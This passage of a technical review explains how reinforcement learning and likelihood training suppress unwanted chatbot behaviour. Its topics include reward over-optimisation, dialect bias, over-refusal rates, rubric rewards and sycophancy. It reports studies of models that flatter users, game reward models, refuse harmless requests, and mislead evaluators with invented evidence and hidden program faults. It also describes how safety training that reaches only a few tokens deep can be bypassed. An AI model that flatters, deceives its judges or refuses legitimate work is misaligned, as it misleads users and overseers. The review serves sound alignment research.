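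DPO still has the problem, even though it skips the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for the length of replies didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More recent work links the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

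σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among replies, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If the gain grows as √(log M), increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by only about 41%.

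Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. But they selected or reweighted a fixed model's replies rather than training a policy, and all the labels came from the gold model.

These curves measure general quality, so a company can't use them to predict when insults will stop. In the table above, insults keep falling long after the harm starts to rise.

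### What the KL penalty can and can't prevent

A KL penalty holds back corrections as well as mistakes. At β = 1, it limits sarcasm to 21% but leaves one insult in every 310 replies. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, adding a penalty raised the trained reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The effect was like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

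The penalty works best against text that the original model would almost never write. If a piece of nonsense starts with a probability of one in a trillion and the reward model overrates it by one point, then at β = 0.1 its probability rises at most 22,000-fold, to about one in 45 million. This helps explain why the toxicity experiment by Faal and colleagues produced nonsense only without the penalty. Sarcasm starts at 9%, so the same one-point error is enough to make nearly every reply sarcastic. A bot that is always sarcastic has a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.09), or about 2.4, well below the 8 units that Aouad and colleagues explored.

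Some faults also persist under a strong penalty. When Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator with a learned quality score as the reward, its long translations became more repetitive as the score rose, even with a large β. The scorer's training data contained very few long or repetitive translations. The scorer gave an average of 42.7 to translations in which over 40% of three-word sequences were repeats, and 42.3 to those in which under 20% were.

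### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also train several reward models and hope they make different mistakes. Suppose only one of three overrates sarcasm by a point. Averaging their scores cuts the error to a third of a point, but at β = 0.1 the ideal policy is still sarcastic 74% of the time. If the company uses the lowest of the three scores instead, the error disappears and sarcasm stays at about 9%. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that cautious ways of combining scores reduced over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

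The benefit of using several reward models depends on how independent their mistakes are. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the models have no shared bias, the average loss of quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so four times as many models would halve it. But reward models often come from the same base model and learn from the same annotators, so they tend to share flaws. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which groups of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the models in these groups shared some flaws, which RL could exploit.

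Combining quite different models doesn't always help either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers, including the model being trained, judged answers to school mathematics problems. The reward was their average confidence that an answer was right. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising.

Using the lowest score helps prevent bad replies from being overrated, but it also means harmless replies are underrated more often. If any one of the reward models wrongly penalises a harmless kind of reply, the combined score will be too low as well.

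### Fresh labels on new output

RL often makes a reward model's mistakes easier to find. Once 94% of the bot's replies are sarcastic, annotators who compare its new replies will almost certainly notice the problem. Their judgements can be used to correct the reward model before RL resumes. This also works for text outside the original data, since the policy generates examples of what the reward model overrates. But it only works if the new replies don't mislead the annotators too.

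Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of RLHF. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But the results also depended on which policy each round started from, and with some choices the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A company therefore can't assume that a corrected reward model will repair a policy damaged by the old one, so it should keep earlier copies of the policy.

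*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. Pang and colleagues consider repeated annotation effective but expensive, especially for tasks such as translation that need bilingual annotators. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model with information from the policy's hidden states, which change during training and can help reveal over-optimised replies. This could reduce the need for new labels, but the hidden states don't contain a human judgement of whether a new kind of reply is acceptable.

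A reward model's better score on a fixed test is a poor substitute for checking new output. The same survey describes reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy trained against them.

### Suppressing dialects and identities

Scoring errors can also remove text that nobody meant to suppress. Toxicity scorers often rate harmless text as toxic because it is in African American English or contains words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, give two reasons: many annotators don't know the dialect and misjudge it, and many toxic comments target minority groups, so the names of those groups become associated with toxicity.

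Suppose a tenth of the bot's polite replies are in a dialect that its scorer wrongly marks down by half a point. In the ideal policy, the dialect's share of polite replies falls to about 4% at β = 0.5 and to 1 in 1,300 at β = 0.1. The company would not detect this by counting insults.

Xu and colleagues measured the damage from four other ways of reducing toxicity in GPT-2. One was further likelihood training on non-toxic comments, and the others used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select the output. They tested how well the models predicted harmless tweets. With one steering method, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and strong steering with another method raised this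 ratio to almost 400. When people compared the models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, every method did worse on prompts in African American English.

Reward models for chatbots have similar problems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of replies in mainstream English and on machine translations of those pairs into African American English. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on the translations, on average. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a reply that gave a PIN when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A dialect bias can therefore weaken the suppression of harmful replies as well as remove harmless ones.

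Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models preferred replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. This matters for RL because it compares different replies to the same prompt. Machine translation may have exaggerated the effect, since speakers had rated the output of one translation tool as only moderately natural. The results were mixed on texts that people had written in both dialects.

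*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found a less consistent bias in ten reward models. They scored the same correct answer slightly differently depending on the dialect of the question, and the direction of the difference changed with the task. This difference doesn't by itself push the policy towards either dialect, since only score differences between replies to the same question matter. In another test, the models scored single words as replies to a fixed question, and words found only in dialect texts scored higher on average than words found only in standard English. Developers therefore can't infer a reward model's preference from a list of words, and need to test whole replies in realistic conversations.

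The most direct remedy is better labels, for example from annotators who know the dialect. Researchers have also tried to train scorers to rely less on identity terms, as Faal and colleagues did with their reward model. But Xu and colleagues considered the debiasing methods available in 2021 far from perfect. It also isn't obvious what the corrected reward should favour. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used standard English. A company would need to ask its customers whether the bot should use their dialect instead of assuming that it should.

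### Does filtering with the same scorer do less damage?

Likelihood training has the same bias when a faulty scorer chooses its data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Every kind of test text became harder to predict, especially text about or by marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Filtering also harmed predictions of tweets in African American English more than predictions of tweets in white-aligned English.

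The filtering did reduce real toxicity. People's average toxicity rating of the models' tweet continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in white-aligned English. Perspective's scores still differed clearly between the dialects after filtering, but the human ratings didn't support that gap. After strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective rated very likely to be toxic were false alarms. Among the strictest model's outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A company that kept training until such scores reached zero would mostly be removing harmless text.

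A single round of filtering, however, limits how much more common a text can become when the scorer mistakenly favours it. If a filter keeps a share s of the data, the relative frequency of anything it keeps can rise by a factor of at most 1/s. Keeping 22% of documents allows at most a 4.5-fold rise, whereas a one-point error under RL at β = 0.1 can change the odds 22,000-fold. If the support bot's company filters only the insult from its log of 100 replies, sarcasm rises from 9% to 9.1%, however highly the scorer rates it. This fits the Sudoku result, where likelihood training did far better with the mislabelled grids.

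The protection disappears if the company filters repeatedly and keeps only the highest-scoring replies. If it keeps the top quarter of the bot's own replies, retrains the bot on them and repeats the process, sarcasm makes up 36% of the data after one round and all of it after two. Filtering also doesn't protect text that the scorer wrongly dislikes. A threshold can remove every example of a harmless dialect, while RL with a finite penalty only makes the dialect less likely. None of the dialect experiments compared RL and filtering with the same scorer, so it is unknown which does more harm in practice.

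### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is another case of suppressing too much. A customer might write "this delay is killing me", and a bot trained to avoid discussing violence might refuse to help. A reward model can cause this if it gives refusals high scores whenever a prompt contains alarming words. SFT can cause it too, as it did in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

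Leading models now refuse harmless requests much less often on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts, 5,914 of them harmless, and found little room left for improvement on the classic over-refusal tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

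The trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals persists. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

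Much of the remaining over-blocking comes from separate classifiers that monitor a model's conversations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which the model's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks in one set of benchmarks, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures describe the whole product, so we can't tell from them whether RL made the model itself too cautious. Anthropic wrote in September that Fable 5.1's updated safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but would still block some harmless uses.

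A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that answers everything also has one. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore tested 19 models on both its 141 biology research prompts and 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse. A company can test its bot in the same way, by pairing real threats with harmless complaints that use similar words. Xue and colleagues also used harmless requests of this kind in training, which sharply reduced needless refusals.

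## What if the behaviour cannot be defined or reliably judged?

Annotators can notice and correct most of the scoring errors described so far, such as overrated sarcasm. Other unwanted behaviour is harder to correct. People may disagree about whether a reply is offensive. They may recognise condescension whenever they see it but be unable to list every form it could take. The text may also give no sign of the fault. If the support bot tells a customer "you're right, the warranty covers that", annotators can't tell from the sentence alone whether it's true.

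Written rules can help with disagreement and with variety. They do much less for a judge who doesn't have the facts.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

Suppose the bot answers a complaint with a dry joke, and 60% of annotators would prefer a plain apology. The apology's score is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, under the Bradley–Terry formula. The gap would be the same whether the joke deeply offended the 60% or they only slightly preferred the apology. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy cuts the odds of the joke relative to the apology by a factor of about 58, so a narrow majority is enough to nearly ban the joke.

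The result also depends on who the annotators are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, in three sets of human preferences. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points for HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers imagine themselves as the user, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 for Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

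These gaps are small, and many of them come from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Two companies could therefore train reward models on reputable human data, and one model could reward a fault that the other penalises.

### Turning written principles into rewards

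The company can replace the annotators' 60:40 vote with a written rule that the bot must not joke about complaints.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, applied this idea with a list of principles called a constitution. The model answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. Supervised fine-tuning then trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices were used to train a reward model, which supplied the reward for RL. The written principles therefore guided both likelihood training and RL.

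OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) used narrower rules. A language model estimated whether simple statements about a reply were true, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply judges the user". Developers added a weighted sum of these estimates, as the safety part of the reward, to an ordinary reward model's score.

Rubrics extend this to different criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is

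r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which describe errors to avoid, had a weight of 0.9. The table applies these weights to two replies the support bot might give about a late parcel.

| Criterion | Weight | Helpful but insulting | Polite but useless |
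|---|---|---|---|
| Says where the parcel is | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains no insult | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Promises no date it can't confirm | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Apologises for the delay | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The insulting reply scores higher. Every criterion here is clear, but the company still has to decide how much an insult matters compared with an unanswered question. The insulting reply also scores only 0.31 points below a perfect one. By the earlier formula, RL could reduce insults from one in a hundred to one in a million only if β were about 0.034 or less. Adding more criteria shrinks this difference further, unless the company gives insults a much larger weight or lets them cancel the whole reward.

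In another version, the judge reads the entire rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues, but it leaves the judge to weigh the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
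|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric methods have an advantage because the test resembles their training reward. But rubric training also raised scores on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% (relative) over a judge without a rubric, so the gain isn't limited to meeting checklists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Using both did better than using either alone.

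These experiments measured the quality of answers, not how often a model did something forbidden, so they are better evidence that rubrics can describe a good answer than that rubrics can suppress unwanted behaviour.

### What the rules leave to the grader

A rubric criterion such as "contains no insult" settles whether insults are allowed, but the grader still has to decide whether "as I have already explained" is an insult. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the grader. Rubrics do make checking easier. When Gunjal and colleagues asked judge models to choose between a good medical answer and a deliberately damaged one, a rubric made judges of every size more accurate, and small judges improved most.

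Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list for all prompts, with criteria such as "response is concise". It did much worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required. A company can't foresee every complaint, so it would probably need a model to write rubrics for new ones, and that model has to be trained too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both a rubric writer and a judge, rewarding them for predicting which of two replies people preferred. If those people liked flattery, the rubric writer can earn reward by writing criteria that favour flattery but look impartial.

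Well-meant rules can also produce the fault directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a catalogue of values for 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. These included empathy, social harmony and supportiveness, which is an ordinary thing to put in a support bot's rubric. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics that emphasised the values and on matching rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

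### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, argues that developers should concentrate on rules about what a model must not do. Cheng reasons that whether a reply is "better" depends on many things at once. For example, what the customer already knows affects both how much detail the reply should have and what tone is suitable. No finite set of comparisons can capture all of this, in Cheng's view, so a reward model learns rough substitutes for quality, such as agreement with the user.

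According to Cheng, a checker can identify errors without knowing what the ideal reply would be. For example, it can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a reply contradicts itself. Each prohibition also rules out some replies, and later prohibitions never bring them back. After enough prohibitions, Cheng expects nearly all the remaining replies to be acceptable.

The first half of that last argument is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A reply can break no prohibition and still be useless, as with the bot that always says "I can't answer". Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. Even in those areas, context matters more than the argument implies. For example, reading out a delivery address is good service if it's the customer's own, but a breach of privacy if it's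 someone else's.

Listing errors also requires someone to think of them. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the pitfalls were too vague or irrelevant to be useful because a language model wrote them, and it is hard for one model to predict another's mistakes. This result doesn't show that prohibitions fail in general, but the company would have to avoid the same problem.

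*C3AI* (2025) compared principles with five sets of human preferences and found that positively framed principles matched people's decisions better than negatively framed ones. Cheng could fairly reply that human preferences are the source of the problem, so matching them does not make a principle better.

Cheng cites a method that only penalises wrong answers yet matches PPO on mathematics tests. But a program can check those answers against known solutions, so nobody has to define or list the errors. Cheng also credits Constitutional AI's prohibitions with making Claude less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But models from different companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the prohibitions. The RL stage of Constitutional AI also used preferences, in the form of judgements about which of two answers was better by a given principle.

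### Sycophancy as a test case

To enforce even a short, clear prohibition on sycophancy, such as "never endorse a false claim", a grader has to identify which claims are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. Their grader first sorts the user's claim into one of seven categories, which include valid, invalid, contested, value-based and unverifiable, and then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. One of these types is leaving out an important objection, so a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence.

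The grader's decisions matched people's about 92% of the time, which shows that the concept can be made fairly precise. But most of that precision comes from knowing whether the claim in a message is valid. The researchers' test messages came with notes on this, which a company's customers don't supply.

Without that knowledge, a reward model may favour agreement, and RL will then increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Their result for a user who holds a false belief is

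change in agreement rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original model's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies.

Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the warranty covers water damage, and the bot agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction, the rate of agreement rises to 40% at β = 0.5 and to 97% at β = 0.1. If corrections score half a point more, it falls to about 8% at β = 0.5. When the original model almost never agrees with an error, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero, so replies about well-established facts change little unless the optimisation is very strong.

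For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then optimised against the reward models by taking several samples from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. This increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

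Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops RL from increasing sycophancy, which is half a point in the warranty example. With that penalty, the bot would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before RL, so suppressing the behaviour would take a larger one. Either penalty requires a detector for agreement, including implied agreement, and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that RL may exploit the detector's mistakes.

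### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier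 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in weights can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off for flattery and the thumbs signal adds two. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.4 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, although neither signal's scores have changed.

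In the thumbs data, people rated answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings by strangers, because people are likely to prefer replies that endorse their own misconceptions, and a stranger may not share those of the prompt's author. Nobody has tested this directly. Chatbot Arena's voters also wrote their own prompts, but that data set differs from Community Alignment in many other ways.

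OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it ran before a release measured it. The model did well on the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, though they were also the people it flattered. Some expert testers, who were fewer than the users, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

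OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so the signal is a plausible but unproven cause. Still, the case shows that RL on several rewards can strengthen a behaviour that the developer's rules discourage, without the developer's measurements revealing it.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

A flattered user could in principle notice the flattery, but in other cases the judge has too little time or information to find the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RL from human feedback (RLHF) makes such errors harder to catch.

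In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The reward model had learned either from people's judgements of such arguments or from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for each one that passed the two easiest available tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with access to the story and three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

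| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before RL | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RL | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. After RL, the models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, passed the evaluators' own tests, and contained fewer of the errors evaluators usually look for. More generally, penalising only the visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide it instead of stopping it.

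However, a re-examination of the code found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The policy was given only the beginning of the story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, this didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the policy could only learn to argue persuasively.

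The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RL. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. The cutting was less severe in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had been shortened.

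The human results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence of what happens when the judge lacks the information needed to spot an error, as with a support bot whose reward model doesn't have the company's refund rules. In support of this reading, Wen and colleagues found that when they rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and people approved wrong outputs far less often than after RL with the flawed rewards. In both studies, giving the judge better information changed what the models learned from the same kind of RL.

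### Does likelihood training avoid the problem?

Likelihood training needs no judge while it runs, but people or models have already chosen its examples. If human agents in the company's log agreed with 20 out of 100 mistaken customers, a bot that imitates them will do so at about the same rate. RL can raise that rate to 97% or lower it towards zero, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

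Models can inherit considerable sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it gives flattering personal advice.

| Test (range across the three models) | Before SFT | After SFT | After preference training |
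|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% |
| Flattering personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% |

SFT made the models better at standing by correct answers but more inclined to echo opinions and flatter. Preference training then increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each data set activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. For every model, the four data sets that activated it most strongly were SFT data. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those data sets caused the behaviour.

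These results count against the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from human preferences. They don't rule out RL with a reward model as a cause, because all three developers used DPO or a related method at the preference stage. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through RL with automatically checkable rewards. OLMo 3's rate of echoing opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in that last stage, even though such rewards don't come from people who like being agreed with.

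When the right answer is known, likelihood training can remove most sycophancy with little computing power. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used true-or-false questions in which the user states an opinion. Before training, SmolLM3 changed its answer to suit the user about 23% of the time. SFT on examples that paired various user opinions with the correct answer cut this to 1%, and GRPO with a reward for correct answers cut it to 5%. With only about 100 test questions, the difference is a few answers, but GRPO used about 60 times as much computing power.

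Mytsyk and colleagues also tried RL without using correct answers for training. The model answers each question several times and, each time, predicts how the other samples will answer. The main part of the reward for an answer is log(x/y), where x is the share of samples that gave it and y is the average predicted share. If 60% of samples say "false" when the average prediction was 40%, this part of the reward for "false" is log 1.5, or about 0.4. The idea is that an honest answer will be more common than predicted. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

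This cut SmolLM3's rate to 4%, close to the results with correct answers, but used about 85 times as much compute as SFT. It worked less reliably on other models. The rate fell by about 9 points for Phi-3 but rose by 1 to 3 points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Because the reward comes entirely from the model's own answers, it can make those answers more consistent but can't correct an error that most of the samples share.

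## Does the suppression last and carry over to new situations?

A bot that insults one customer in a million may have lost the ability to insult people, or it may still have the ability and rarely use it. The rate of insults doesn't show which is true. If the bot still has the ability, an unusual prompt, a bad first word or a later round of training can bring the insults back. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without documents on dangerous biology were closer to lacking an ability, since the missing knowledge was hard to train back in. Training against an output usually removes an ability less thoroughly.

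### What changes inside the network

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a network to see how DPO reduces toxicity. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons in each. The neurons in a layer add to the hidden state x:

amount added = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the neuron's "key", vᵢ is its "value", and f is a function that stays near zero unless x matches the key. When x matches, the neuron activates and shifts the output towards the words its value promotes.

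To find the neurons that favour abuse, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the network's hidden states. The classifier gave them a direction in the hidden state associated with toxicity. They then picked the neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with that direction, and several of these favoured swear words or insults.

DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Yet it barely changed the parameters, and the value vectors of the neurons that promote toxic text could still push the model towards abuse. Many small adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the hidden state away from these neurons' key vectors, so the neurons activated less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven of them by ten, toxicity returned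 to 0.458 and perplexity stayed the same, so DPO had taught the model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text without removing that ability.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, revised part of this account. In four models not yet trained with DPO, they set the toxic neurons' activity to its post-DPO level and measured how far toxicity fell. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the rest increased it. Some neurons reduced toxicity by becoming more active, because their value vectors point away from toxicity.

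Restoring toxicity in a larger model may therefore take more than changing seven neurons. But the values pointed in almost the same direction before and after DPO in all four models, which supports the view that DPO doesn't erase what the neurons can do.

Neither study tested RL with a reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small and scattered because DPO, like most RL from human feedback, discourages large departures from the reference model. If so, RL with a KL penalty probably also bypasses the model's ability to produce abuse instead of removing it.

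### Suppression that stops after a few tokens

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so training can make an insult rare by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that all the support bot's insults begin with "Only", that 2% of its replies begin with this word, and that half of those turn into insults. The insult rate is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100. If training cuts the probability of starting with "Only" to 0.00002 and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 1 in 100,000, but half of the replies that start with "Only" still turn into insults.

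In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. They collected 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. At every token of these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token probabilities and those of the base model, which had no safety training. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had hardly changed how the model would continue a harmful answer after its first few tokens.

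A second test showed why changing the opening of a reply is enough to pass ordinary safety tests. The base Llama 2 model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". This required no further training because the model had already learned from its pretraining data that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

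SFT and RL both encourage this shortcut. People who write SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In RL, the policy soon learns to open with a refusal and rarely samples a harmful opening. The shortage of bad samples that limits RL on rare insults therefore also limits how far into a reply its suppression reaches.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 "recovery examples", with the loss

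L = −log π_θ(refusal | request, first k tokens of a harmful answer)

Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data also included ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, to keep the model useful. The table shows how often replies were harmful when they already contained the start of a harmful answer.

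| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

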